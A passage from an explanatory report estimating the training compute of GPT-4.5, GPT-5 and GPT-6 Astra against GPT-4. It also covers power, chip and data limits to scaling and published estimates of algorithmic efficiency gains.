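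Synthetic data, meaning training text that a model generates, would have required much more compute. Epoch estimated that step-by-step reasoning improves a model's output about as much as ten times the training compute would, but takes ten times as much compute to run. A model could then write text good enough to train a successor with ten times its compute, but generating that text would take about as much compute as training the successor. This would have doubled the compute needed by a developer in 2025 who already needed three times as many chips as it had. On this reasoning, GPT-4 also couldn't have written the data for a model a hundred times larger, since each step covers only a factor of ten. Epoch called the estimate very speculative and knew of no success at this scale in pre-training. Synthetic data works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

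The limited supply of training text would have been a problem for a hundredfold run in 2025 and could have reduced the benefit of the extra compute, but it was a smaller obstacle than the shortage of chips.

### The forecasts of a slowdown

In 2024 some writers expected the growth in raw compute to slow soon after GPT-5. Their arguments were about money and construction time.

The financial argument was based on how quickly training costs were rising. GPT-4 cost something like $100 million to train, and each generation seemed to cost about 30 times as much as the last, which gives about $2.5 billion for GPT-5, $75 billion for GPT-6 and $2 trillion for GPT-7. On this view, each model has to be impressive enough to persuade investors to pay for the next, and the process stops when one isn't. The argument placed the financial difficulty at GPT-6. It did not rule out a hundredfold GPT-5, since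 $2.5 billion is more than the $1.5 billion minimum worked out above.

A similar argument concerned the time needed to build data centres. If GPT-5 used ten times as many chips as GPT-4, it would need around 250 MW, already more than the largest data centres of the time. Another tenfold increase would need about 2.5 GW, and a site of that size might take until 2028 to build. Even proponents held this argument tentatively, and one put the chance of a marked slowdown directly after GPT-5 at only 33%. Critics replied that a developer could spread a run over several sites, as Google had reportedly done for Gemini Ultra.

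*Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, Epoch AI's August 2024 study, made the opposing case. Training compute had been growing about fourfold a year. Epoch examined four limits that could stop that growth before 2030 and estimated how large a training run each would allow.

| Limit | Supply expected by 2030 | Largest run it would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
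| Power across linked sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP |

The study concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030. To estimate the power required, Epoch started from the 27 MW that Meta's cluster for Llama 3.1 needed and multiplied it by 5,000, because the run would be that many times as large as Llama 3.1's. Epoch expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to halve the power needed, and runs to last three times as long. Together these divide the power by 24, giving about 6 GW.

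Latency, the least familiar of the limits, barely matters for a hundredfold run. The chips must finish one batch of text before starting the next, and each batch has to pass through the model's layers in order, so more chips can't shorten the calculation indefinitely. GPT-4 is rumoured to have used batches of 60 million tokens. At that size, 84 trillion tokens make 1.4 million batches, which leaves about six seconds for each in a 100-day run. The minimum time per batch would be only 0.4 seconds even for a model with a thousand layers, at 400 microseconds a layer.

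On the same numbers, linking sites seems to have been workable. After each batch, the sites have to combine their updates to the model's parameters. Epoch's method gives about 1.4 seconds for this step, for a model of 4.2 trillion parameters and a single 2024-design network switch between sites. That is a significant part of six seconds, but more switches would shorten it.

The lowest figure in the table is almost five times 2.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so the study strongly supports the feasibility of a hundredfold run by 2030, but offers only weak support for one by 2025. The largest models of August 2024 used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At the fourfold yearly growth that Epoch was defending, training runs would reach 2.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP in spring 2027.

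### What has happened to the limits since

**Power** has grown quickly. In February 2025, xAI began clearing land next to an existing building for Colossus 2, and Epoch AI estimates that the site had 946 MW of capacity for computing hardware by June 2026. xAI avoided waiting for a grid connection by installing gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because approval was faster there. This timeline is hard to reconcile with the view that a gigawatt site takes many years. The slowdown forecast was more accurate about 2.5 GW sites. No site has reached that size, and the largest one in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* is due to have 2,263 MW in 2028. But newer chips perform more computation per watt. Including an allowance for cooling, Colossus 2 needs between 1.0 and 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with 1.7 for an actual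 H100, so compute has grown faster than power.

Chip production has roughly followed Epoch AI's 2024 projection that the number of chips made would grow by 30% to 100% a year and the speed of each by 44%, increasing total computing power 1.9 to 2.9 times a year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, training runs can keep growing fourfold a year only if developers train for longer or give the largest run a bigger share of the world's chips, and neither can continue indefinitely. Longer training had supplied about a third of total growth since 2018, according to Epoch AI, which expects runs to reach the nine-month limit around 2027.

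Companies have found the money so far. Anthropic, for example, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But there are signs of strain. In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was about to exceed the cash their operations generate.

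There is less evidence on data. xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. That could just as easily be due to weaker methods at xAI as to worse text. Latency is still a distant concern, since Epoch's lower bound for the limit it sets is 6,000 times the largest known run.

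Newer forecasts of a slowdown give a later date. *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, and that natural text will run out around the same time. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* still gives continued growth to 2030 as the most likely outcome. It lists a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons the trend might break.

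### The largest runs of late 2026

By November 2026 at least two sites had more than a million H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 had about 1.11 million, at an estimated capital cost of $35.8 billion. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, reached 1.02 million at the start of that month, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. New Carlisle had fewer, at 818,000, but the most power, at 1,037 MW. Any of the three could complete a hundredfold run in less than 100 days if its users devoted the whole site to the run.

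No credible public estimate puts any model at 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP or more. The largest known run is still Grok 4, from July 2025, which Epoch AI estimated at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 24 times GPT-4's compute. That estimate is uncertain because it relies on public statements by xAI that Epoch AI describes as often vague. But it is plausible given the hardware, since Colossus, at its February 2025 size, could have done that much computation in about 72 days. By Epoch AI's estimates, the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025.

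In September 2025, after GPT-5 came out, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) still asked forecasters whether anyone would train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027. That is about half the compute of a training run a hundred times larger than GPT-4's.

The lack of an estimate is only weak evidence that nobody has done a hundredfold run since, because most leading developers keep their training compute secret. Grok 4 may hold the record partly because xAI says more about its hardware than its competitors do. Epoch AI finds that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If compute kept growing at that rate from Grok 4, it would reach 2.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP around June 2026, so a model of that size may already exist without any public record of its compute.

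## How much compute went into GPT-4.5 and GPT-5?

GPT-4.5 probably used about ten times GPT-4's raw compute, and GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has confirmed neither. Outsiders can estimate the size of GPT-4.5's training run from what they know about its hardware, but for GPT-5 they have had to rely mostly on what they know about OpenAI's resources and what its competitors were doing.

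### GPT-4.5's training run

OpenAI began work on GPT-4.5 about two years before the training run, in anticipation of a new computing cluster, according to *Training and Deploying GPT-4.5*, ZenML's summary of an OpenAI video. On 12 February 2025, Sam Altman confirmed that GPT-4.5 was the model OpenAI called Orion internally. In the same post, which the reference page *GPT 5* reproduces, he described it as OpenAI's "last non-chain-of-thought model", meaning the last one that answers without first working through the problem in writing. OpenAI released it on 27 February.

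OpenAI may originally have meant Orion to be GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) treats this as likely and notes that many people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023. But under OpenAI's numbering convention, the team's aim of a tenfold increase fits the name GPT-4.5 better.

OpenAI has published no FLOP figure for GPT-4.5. In *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025), the company called the model "very large and compute-intensive" and said that every new order of magnitude of compute brings novel capabilities. The news article *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* took this as a hint that compute had risen tenfold. That reading is reasonable, but OpenAI's remark doesn't confirm it.

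Epoch AI had better evidence about the hardware than about the FLOP, so it estimated the number of chips and the length of the run. It estimated 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, based on satellite images of Microsoft's site in Goodyear, Arizona, and a third-party estimate. The run probably went from May to September 2024, and Epoch put its length at 90 to 165 days. Both ranges span the 10th to 90th percentiles.

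The same chip formula as before, with 40% utilisation and 16-bit arithmetic, converts these ranges to FLOP. The geometric midpoints, about 63,000 chips and 122 days, give 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 13 times GPT-4's compute. The low ends of both ranges give 6 times GPT-4's compute, and the high ends give 27 times. If the errors in chips and days are independent, they are unlikely to be extreme in the same direction, and the 80% range is about 7 to 22 times. This range leaves out uncertainty about GPT-4's compute. It also assumes that OpenAI didn't use 8-bit arithmetic, which could have as much as doubled the total.

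In the company video, Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said that no single cluster had enough compute, so the team had to train across several. If some of those clusters were outside Goodyear, counting only that site's chips leaves out some of the compute used in the run.

Epoch AI's list of the largest models has a much lower figure for GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or three times GPT-4's compute. Epoch based this figure on the model's benchmark scores rather than its hardware. The method is usually off by a factor of 1.1 to 5, so the fourfold gap between the two estimates could be error. It could also mean that GPT-4.5 scored like a model with a quarter of its compute. The hardware estimate is the better guide to raw compute because it doesn't depend on how well the model performs.

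In GPT-4.5's system card, a report on its safety tests, OpenAI (2025) described the model as "improving on GPT-4's computational efficiency by more than 10x". Read literally, this refers to the efficiency multiplier A. Combined with 13 times the FLOP, it would put GPT-4.5 at over a hundred times GPT-4's effective compute. But the phrase comes directly after a description of GPT-4.5 as OpenAI's largest language model, and the team had been aiming for a factor of ten overall, so it may just loosely mean that effective compute had risen more than tenfold. The card doesn't define the measure, so it is weak evidence for either reading.

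### What ten times the compute bought

GPT-4.5 is the closest available public test of the effect of more pre-training alone, because OpenAI released it without reasoning training. The scores below are OpenAI's own. The last column shows how much the share of wrong or missing answers fell from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (a small reasoning model) | Fall in errors, GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 |
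|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15% | 39% |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% | 38% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% | 30% |
| MMMLU (general knowledge in many languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% | 19% |
| MMMU (questions with images) | 69.1% | 74.4% | – | 17% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% | 12% |
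| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% | 11% |

Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4o used 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so GPT-4.5 used roughly 12 times as much. It scored higher than GPT-4o on every test, with the largest gain in factual recall, where a small model has little room to store facts. But on mathematics, science and bug fixing, it scored lower than a reasoning model that was far cheaper to run.

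Other comparisons gave similar results. Human testers preferred GPT-4.5's answers to GPT-4o's for 57% to 63% of queries, depending on the category. METR ran quick experiments on an early version and found that it performed between GPT-4o and o1, with a time horizon of around 30 minutes. OpenAI wrote in the system card that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model" and that it scored below o1 and o3-mini on most of the company's tests for dangerous capabilities.

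GPT-4.5 was also much more expensive than GPT-4o. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $15 for the version of GPT-4o that ran in ChatGPT. At launch, the company said that GPT-4.5 was not a replacement for GPT-4o and that it hadn't decided whether to keep offering GPT-4.5 to developers.

GPT-4.5 disappointed many observers. Some had treated the model, also called Orion, as a bellwether for scaling pre-training, according to Kowatek's *OpenAI unveils GPT-4.5 'Orion,' its largest AI model yet*. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Its Largest AI Model Yet in Research Preview* (2025) reported that GPT-4.5 trailed Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on programming tests, and linked the release to OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's suggestion that simply adding data and compute was bringing diminishing returns. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch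 AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than an earlier, smaller Anthropic model, which was "a big disaster" from the company's point of view.

Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025) quoted Bob McGrew, previously OpenAI's chief research officer, who drew a narrower conclusion. Since o1 beat GPT-4.5 on most problems, he argued, pre-training was not the best use of compute *in 2025*, though on this view it still worked as before. He expected it to become competitive again once reasoning training had used up its easy gains and reached "log-linear returns", where each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same improvement.

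McGrew's reading fits the table better than the claim that scaling had stopped working. But the test has several flaws, and they don't all point the same way:

- OpenAI changed more than the amount of pre-training. It also credited new architecture, new optimisation methods and new post-training techniques that used data from smaller models. Some of the improvement over GPT-4o belongs to those.
- GPT-4o was itself a newer model than GPT-4, with a year of better methods behind it. Measured against the original GPT-4, the gains would look larger.
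- Text may have held the model back. A member of the team said in the company video that, from GPT-4.5 onwards, data had become more of a constraint than compute for some aspects of the work. A tenfold run with enough good text might have done better.
- OpenAI expected GPT-4.5 to be a stronger foundation for reasoning training, and the released model can't test that.

And of course it is one run, with about a tenth of the compute that a hundredfold increase requires.

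### Why OpenAI would train GPT-5 with less

Epoch AI published its explanation in September 2025, a month after GPT-5 came out. Until 2024, developers typically spent about a hundred times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Then the techniques behind reasoning models made it useful to scale up post-training as well, and tripling a small budget is much cheaper than tripling a large one. As an illustration, Epoch compared a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training to an equally good one that uses the new techniques. The second needs the same $2 million of post-training but only $20 million of pre-training. (Epoch considers this tenfold saving a rough estimate that varies by benchmark.)

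This explains how a smaller run could beat GPT-4.5, but not why OpenAI didn't apply the new techniques to GPT-4.5 itself, or keep post-training a smaller model until its total compute matched GPT-4.5's. Epoch argues that reasoning training takes a lot of preparation. Researchers need to collect suitable tasks and run many experiments, and each experiment takes more compute with a bigger model, because the model has to work through the tasks during training. OpenAI had little time for this because Anthropic's models had been consistently better at coding and customers had been waiting for GPT-5 for almost two years. So, according to Epoch, OpenAI scaled post-training on a smaller model as far as it could and released the result in August.

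OpenAI's supply of chips would have pushed it the same way. You's estimate was that the company had around 500,000 GPUs (the type of chip used for AI training) at the start of 2025. He also estimated that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, half of what a hundredfold increase would require, would have needed at least 200,000 of them for months. He told Transformer that using so many for one run "would be pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI also needed the chips to serve users and run experiments.

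Another possible explanation is that OpenAI could have trained a much larger model but could not have served it to hundreds of millions of people. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* argues that a flagship model with trillions of parameters needs groups of tightly linked chips with several terabytes of fast memory between them, and that Nvidia's systems were about a year behind in providing this. OpenAI depended on Nvidia, while Google had its own chips. Epoch gives less weight to the cost of serving users, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then distilled it, which means training a smaller, cheaper model to imitate it.

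How OpenAI handled GPT-4.5 suggests that serving costs mattered more than Epoch allows. After training it with more compute than any of its earlier models, the company priced it too high for ordinary use and openly considered withdrawing it. Still, both explanations predict a smaller GPT-5, and neither requires pre-training to have stopped working.

### Putting a number on GPT-5

None of this gives a FLOP count. According to Epoch AI, most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Epoch's central estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, based on Anthropic's comments about the cost, is 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 1.6 times GPT-4's compute. Over the same period, the compute used in the largest training runs grew fivefold a year, but those runs didn't produce clearly better models.

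Epoch uses "less than three times" to describe most leading models. For GPT-5 specifically, it claims only that the model very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5.

A small model can also take a lot of compute to train, because a developer can train it on far more text than is compute-optimal. GPT-5's low price shows that it is cheap to run, which depends mainly on how many parameters are active for each token. If GPT-5 has 260 billion active parameters and OpenAI trained it on 310 trillion tokens, the 6ND rule gives 4.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP before any reinforcement learning. That is 23 times GPT-4's compute and more than the central estimate for GPT-4.5.

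That amount of text is about 20 times the largest known training sets of 2024, which seems too high, but OpenAI does seem to train small models on huge amounts of text. It reported that gpt-oss-120b, a freely downloadable model released in the same month as GPT-5, took 2.1 million H100-hours to train. Only about 5 billion of that model's parameters are active for each token, so if nearly all of the time went on pre-training, OpenAI used between 100 and 200 trillion tokens, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. Still, both numbers in the GPT-5 example are guesses that no public evidence directly supports.

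In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Brockman called Astra "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs". GPT-5's run therefore used 100,000 or fewer, which sets a rough upper limit on its compute. With 100,000 H100s, reaching a hundred times GPT-4's raw compute would take 608 days, or about ten months with 8-bit arithmetic. Unless OpenAI had a large number of newer chips very early in 2025, GPT-5 can't have reached that level.

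Brockman's statement is the strongest evidence on GPT-5's compute because it comes from OpenAI and doesn't rely on a guess about the model's size. The best guess below the limit it implies is a few times GPT-4's compute. About 20 times is a reasonable maximum if Epoch is right that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5.

### What a count of the final run leaves out

All of these figures cover only the final training run. For OpenAI in 2024, that was a small part of the total. Epoch AI reconstructed the company's spending on compute that year from press reports about documents that OpenAI had shown to investors:

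| Use of compute | Cost in 2024 |
|---|---|
| "Training" | $3 billion |
| "Research" | about $2 billion |
| Serving users | $1.8 billion |

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates training from research, so Epoch combines their costs into a single figure of $5 billion for research and development. Epoch inferred the research figure from documents that spread $1 billion of costs over several years, which Epoch took to mean two. The documents date from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter of that year are projections.

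The final training runs seem to have taken a modest share of that $5 billion. Epoch's ranges for chips, days and hourly price imply that GPT-4.5's final run cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion, with a midpoint of about $390 million. At $2 per H100-hour, GPT-4o's final run cost less than $70 million even at the top of its range. If every model released in this period was at its high end, the total would be around $1.5 billion, still under a third of the research and development budget. The rest went to experiments, rehearsals and unreleased models. The GPT-4.5 team, for example, mentioned several "very large de-risking runs" before the final one.

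Like OpenAI, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai used a minority of their research compute for final training runs, according to the disclosures they made when they went public. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists this as a March 2026 finding.

Whether GPT-5 used more compute than GPT-4.5 can depend on whether we count only the final training run or all of development. Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop, despite its smaller final run. It cites projections that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute would grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

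A hundredfold increase does appear if a year of OpenAI's research compute is compared with GPT-4's final training run. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024 would buy about 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 170 times as much as that run used. A fair comparison would also include the experiments behind GPT-4, but there is no good public figure for those. Still, by 2024 OpenAI was paying each year for more than a hundred times the compute of GPT-4's final run, and it chose to spread that compute over many projects.

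Synthetic data and distillation raise a different problem, because the missing compute went into another model. If OpenAI used GPT-4.5 to write training text for GPT-5, it's unclear whether GPT-5's total should include GPT-4.5's training run. Assuming GPT-5's own training used 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, its total would be about 3 times GPT-4's without that run and 16 times with it. The case for including it is that GPT-5 couldn't have been as good without the larger model. But one large model can teach any number of smaller ones, and adding all of its training compute to each one's total would count the same FLOP many times.

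Developers occasionally rule this out for a particular model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no larger or more expensive model was involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4.5 was post-trained partly on data from smaller models.

What counts as "GPT-5" is ambiguous. In a February 2025 post, Altman promised a system that would combine several of OpenAI's technologies, including o3, so a full count of its compute would have to cover more than one model.

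### GPT-6

In the same September 2025 analysis, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Reasoning training couldn't keep growing for long without adding substantially to total compute. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at 1% of pre-training compute would match it in eight months, and tripling it from there would double the compute for the whole run. OpenAI was also about to receive far more chips. Epoch's main doubt was whether there would be enough good text and enough tasks for reinforcement learning.

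The prediction seems to have been right. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and said the model came from its largest-ever training run, on more than 100,000 GPUs at the Stargate site in Texas, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported. If "largest" refers to compute, Astra used more than GPT-4.5. OpenAI gave no FLOP figure, and Brockman declined to discuss the model's size, its architecture or whether OpenAI had pre-trained it from scratch. The company's release page, *GPT-6 Astra*, mentions large investments in both pre-training and reinforcement learning but doesn't give the split between them. You's forecast that nobody would do a new *pre-training* run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027 could therefore still be correct.

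The hardware allows a rough estimate of Astra's compute. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that OpenAI had used about 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, with 400,000 GPUs to come online next. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) at one point describes the 100,000 as server racks, but such a rack holds 72 GPUs, which would make about seven million, more than OpenAI has. Each chip is about two and a half times as fast as an H100. In 100 days at 40% utilisation, 100,000 of them would do 8.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 41 times GPT-4's compute. Reaching 100 times would take about eight months, or four with 8-bit arithmetic. The length of the run and the precision aren't public, so Astra could have used more or less than 100 times GPT-4's compute.

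Astra's price is also evidence about why GPT-5 was small. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Astra. GPT-4.5 cost more than seven times as much for input and exactly three times as much for output. Nesov had expected a window in 2026 when OpenAI's hardware for serving large models would catch up. The lower price is consistent with that, but it could equally mean that Astra has fewer active parameters than GPT-4.5 and that most of the additional compute went into training it for longer.

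## How much do better algorithms and data multiply compute?

If GPT-5 used only a few times GPT-4's raw compute, most of a hundredfold increase in effective compute had to come from the efficiency multiplier A. Published estimates of how fast A grows range from about 2 to 60 times a year. Over two years, growth of 3 times a year gives a multiplier of 9, while 10 times a year gives 100 and 60 times a year gives 3,600. The estimates differ partly because researchers measure different things under the same name, and partly because developers rarely publish how much compute their best models took.

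### Fitting a trend to published models

Most discussions start from the 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, who fitted a scaling law with a date term to published language models. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halves every 8.4 months, a gain of about 2.7 times a year, which people usually round to 3. The 95% interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 1.8 to 6.3 times a year, but it assumes the equation has the right form. Ho and colleagues tried around 90 versions of the equation. When they pooled the ten that best predicted models left out of the fit, the central estimate barely moved, but the interval widened to between 1.6 and 256 times a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 newsletter by one of the paper's authors, gives an interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year for the original estimate after an update to the data.

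The main difficulty is that later models were usually both larger and better designed, so the fit has to separate the effect of compute from the effect of better methods. Parker Whitfill criticized the paper for giving every model of the same date the same multiplier, which he argued can bias the result in either direction. He also argued that true growth could be as much as nine times slower. If that means the exponential growth rate is nine times smaller, growth would be about 1.13 times a year instead of 3 times. The newsletter's author calls the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own work.

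The measured rate of progress also depends on the performance target. In image recognition, Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that an easy target like this makes better methods look unimportant, because an early model can reach it with a bit more compute. With a hard target, the early model might need an enormous amount of compute, which makes nearly all the progress appear to come from better methods. A later scaling-law fit for image models found that the compute needed halved every nine months, or fell 2.5-fold a year.

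### Using benchmark scores instead

Predicting Wikipedia text is a long way from what people now use these models for. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured progress with benchmark scores. No single benchmark lasts long enough for this, because models go from failing nearly all of it to passing nearly all of it within a few years. So they combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, using the fact that many models had taken several of the same tests. Each model gets a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D. A model scores 50% on a benchmark when C equals D. (The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same approach on a different scale.)

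They then related capability to training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is how much capability a model gains from more compute, and b is the quality of its methods and data. To keep the two separate, the estimate of k comes from families of models that a developer trained with the same recipe at different sizes. Only three families had enough data, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models each. The average k was 0.168.

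With k fixed, b includes any gain that compute doesn't explain. The capability of leading models rose by about 0.55 a year. If their compute grew about 4.5-fold a year, compute accounts for 0.168 × ln 4.5, or 0.25, of that rise, and the remaining 0.30 is attributed to better methods. To gain 0.30 from compute alone, a developer would need e^(0.30/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute each year. That is the paper's central estimate, with a range of 1 to 50 times a year.

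The range is so wide mainly because k is in the denominator of an exponent:

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b | Efficiency gain per year (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 times (2 to 10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 times (1 to 10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 times (7 to 50) |

A low k raises the estimate in two ways. Compute explains less of the observed improvement, so b has to rise faster, and each unit of b is equivalent to more compute. The researchers distrust the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. Without it, the estimate would be 4 to 5 times a year, close to the 2024 figure.

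The same paper gets a factor of about 9 a year, with a range of 3 to 40, by following the most efficient models at each date (those with the highest b), whoever made them, instead of the most capable ones. The lower figure, for the most capable models, is more relevant to a company trying to build the best model, because it can't assume that it also has the best methods.

Both figures cover more than the 2024 estimate does. A benchmark score reflects everything the developer did to the model, including post-training, and it also rises when a reasoning model spends longer on its answers. The compute figures mostly cover pre-training, so b includes any gain from those other sources.

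### Catching up and moving the frontier

The highest estimates measure catch-up progress, which is the fall in compute needed to reach a capability level that some model has already reached. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), written by Aaron Scher for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, distinguishes this from frontier progress, which is the improvement in the best models that comes from better methods.

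Suppose the best model of 2023 took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and two years later a developer matches it with 10²³. Catch-up progress has been a hundredfold, which anyone can calculate from the two compute figures. Frontier progress depends on how much compute the methods of 2023 would have needed to match the best model of 2025, and nobody will ever run that experiment. A claim that a new leading model has a hundred times its predecessor's effective compute is a claim about frontier progress.

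The two would be equal if better methods saved the same proportion of compute at every level of capability and if developers worked independently. In practice, a developer that is catching up knows that the goal is achievable and may know roughly how the leader got there. It can also train on the leader's output, while the leader has no better model to learn from. DistilBERT, an early model trained this way, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from, BERT, with about 3% of BERT's training compute. This is a saving of more than thirtyfold if BERT's own training isn't counted.

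Scher measured catch-up directly, using scores from the Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks run by the company Artificial Analysis. He set thresholds five points apart. For each one, he listed the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, and fitted a line through their compute and release dates. The median result was a 16-fold fall in required compute per year. An average using weights he chose himself gave a 57-fold fall, which he rounds to 60.

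The rates for individual thresholds ranged from 2x to 30,000x a year, and the highest one shows how the method can go wrong. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to pass 45 points, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the same mark about a week later with far less compute. The gap was so large because Grok 3 had used a lot of compute for its score, not because the state of the art had improved that much in a week.

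In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic suggested a couple of such inefficient models accounted for the whole result. Scher removed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, but the average fell only to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic withdrew that claim but still thought the method was unreliable because its results were so scattered. He also noted that newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks or trained on their questions.

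A comparison of two Alibaba models avoids some of these problems. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the compute and scored higher. That rate of improvement is equivalent to about a 40-fold saving per year. The newer model reasoned before answering, which gave it an advantage, but the two models' scores were also very close without post-training, so reasoning can't account for the whole saving. This is still only one pair, and Scher chose it partly because both models were unusually efficient for their time.

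Scher's overall estimate for catch-up is 20 times a year (80% interval 2 to 200), which is lower than his headline figure. The median of 16 summarizes his data better because a single odd threshold can't change it much. Neither figure is a good estimate of frontier progress.

### What a multiplier is made of

Rates like these are hard to reconcile with how little the models seem to have changed. OpenAI released GPT-2 almost six years before the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3. If efficiency had grown tenfold each year, DeepSeek's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. But both models are transformers, and most of the published differences between them are modest refinements.

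One of the larger refinements is the mixture of experts. A standard "dense" transformer uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides part of the network into many sections, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. The model can therefore have far more parameters than it uses for any one token. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) reviewed controlled comparisons and estimated that this design reduces training compute by about a factor of two. GPT-4 is rumoured to have been a mixture of experts already. If so, this gain is part of the baseline for any comparison with GPT-4.

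Gundlach and colleagues measured other changes themselves. They took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, put back one older component at a time, and recorded how much more compute it needed to reach the same prediction error:

| Change | Saving in training compute |
|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each step of the network, not after it | 1.87 times |
| AdamW in place of simple gradient descent (rules for adjusting the parameters) | 1.67 times |
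| Rotary position encoding (how the model keeps track of word order) | 1.44 times |
| SwiGLU activation (the function applied inside each layer) | 1.17 times |
| Newer schedules for the size of each adjustment | under 1.05 times |

Multiplying such numbers together gives too high a total. When Gundlach and colleagues undid four transformer-era changes at once, efficiency fell by a factor of only 1.33, compared with 3.55 from multiplying the separate results. For all the changes they tested since the LSTM, the main network design before the transformer, the real total was 7.9 times instead of 21.7. They suggest that an old component performs worse inside a modern network than in the one it was designed for, so swapping parts one by one exaggerates the value of each.

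Even with generous allowances for the things they didn't test (2 times for mixture of experts, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens), the total gain at this small scale is about 76 times. The trend that Ho and colleagues found in 2024 implies a gain of 22,000 times over roughly the same period, which is about 290 times as large.

### Gains that grow with scale

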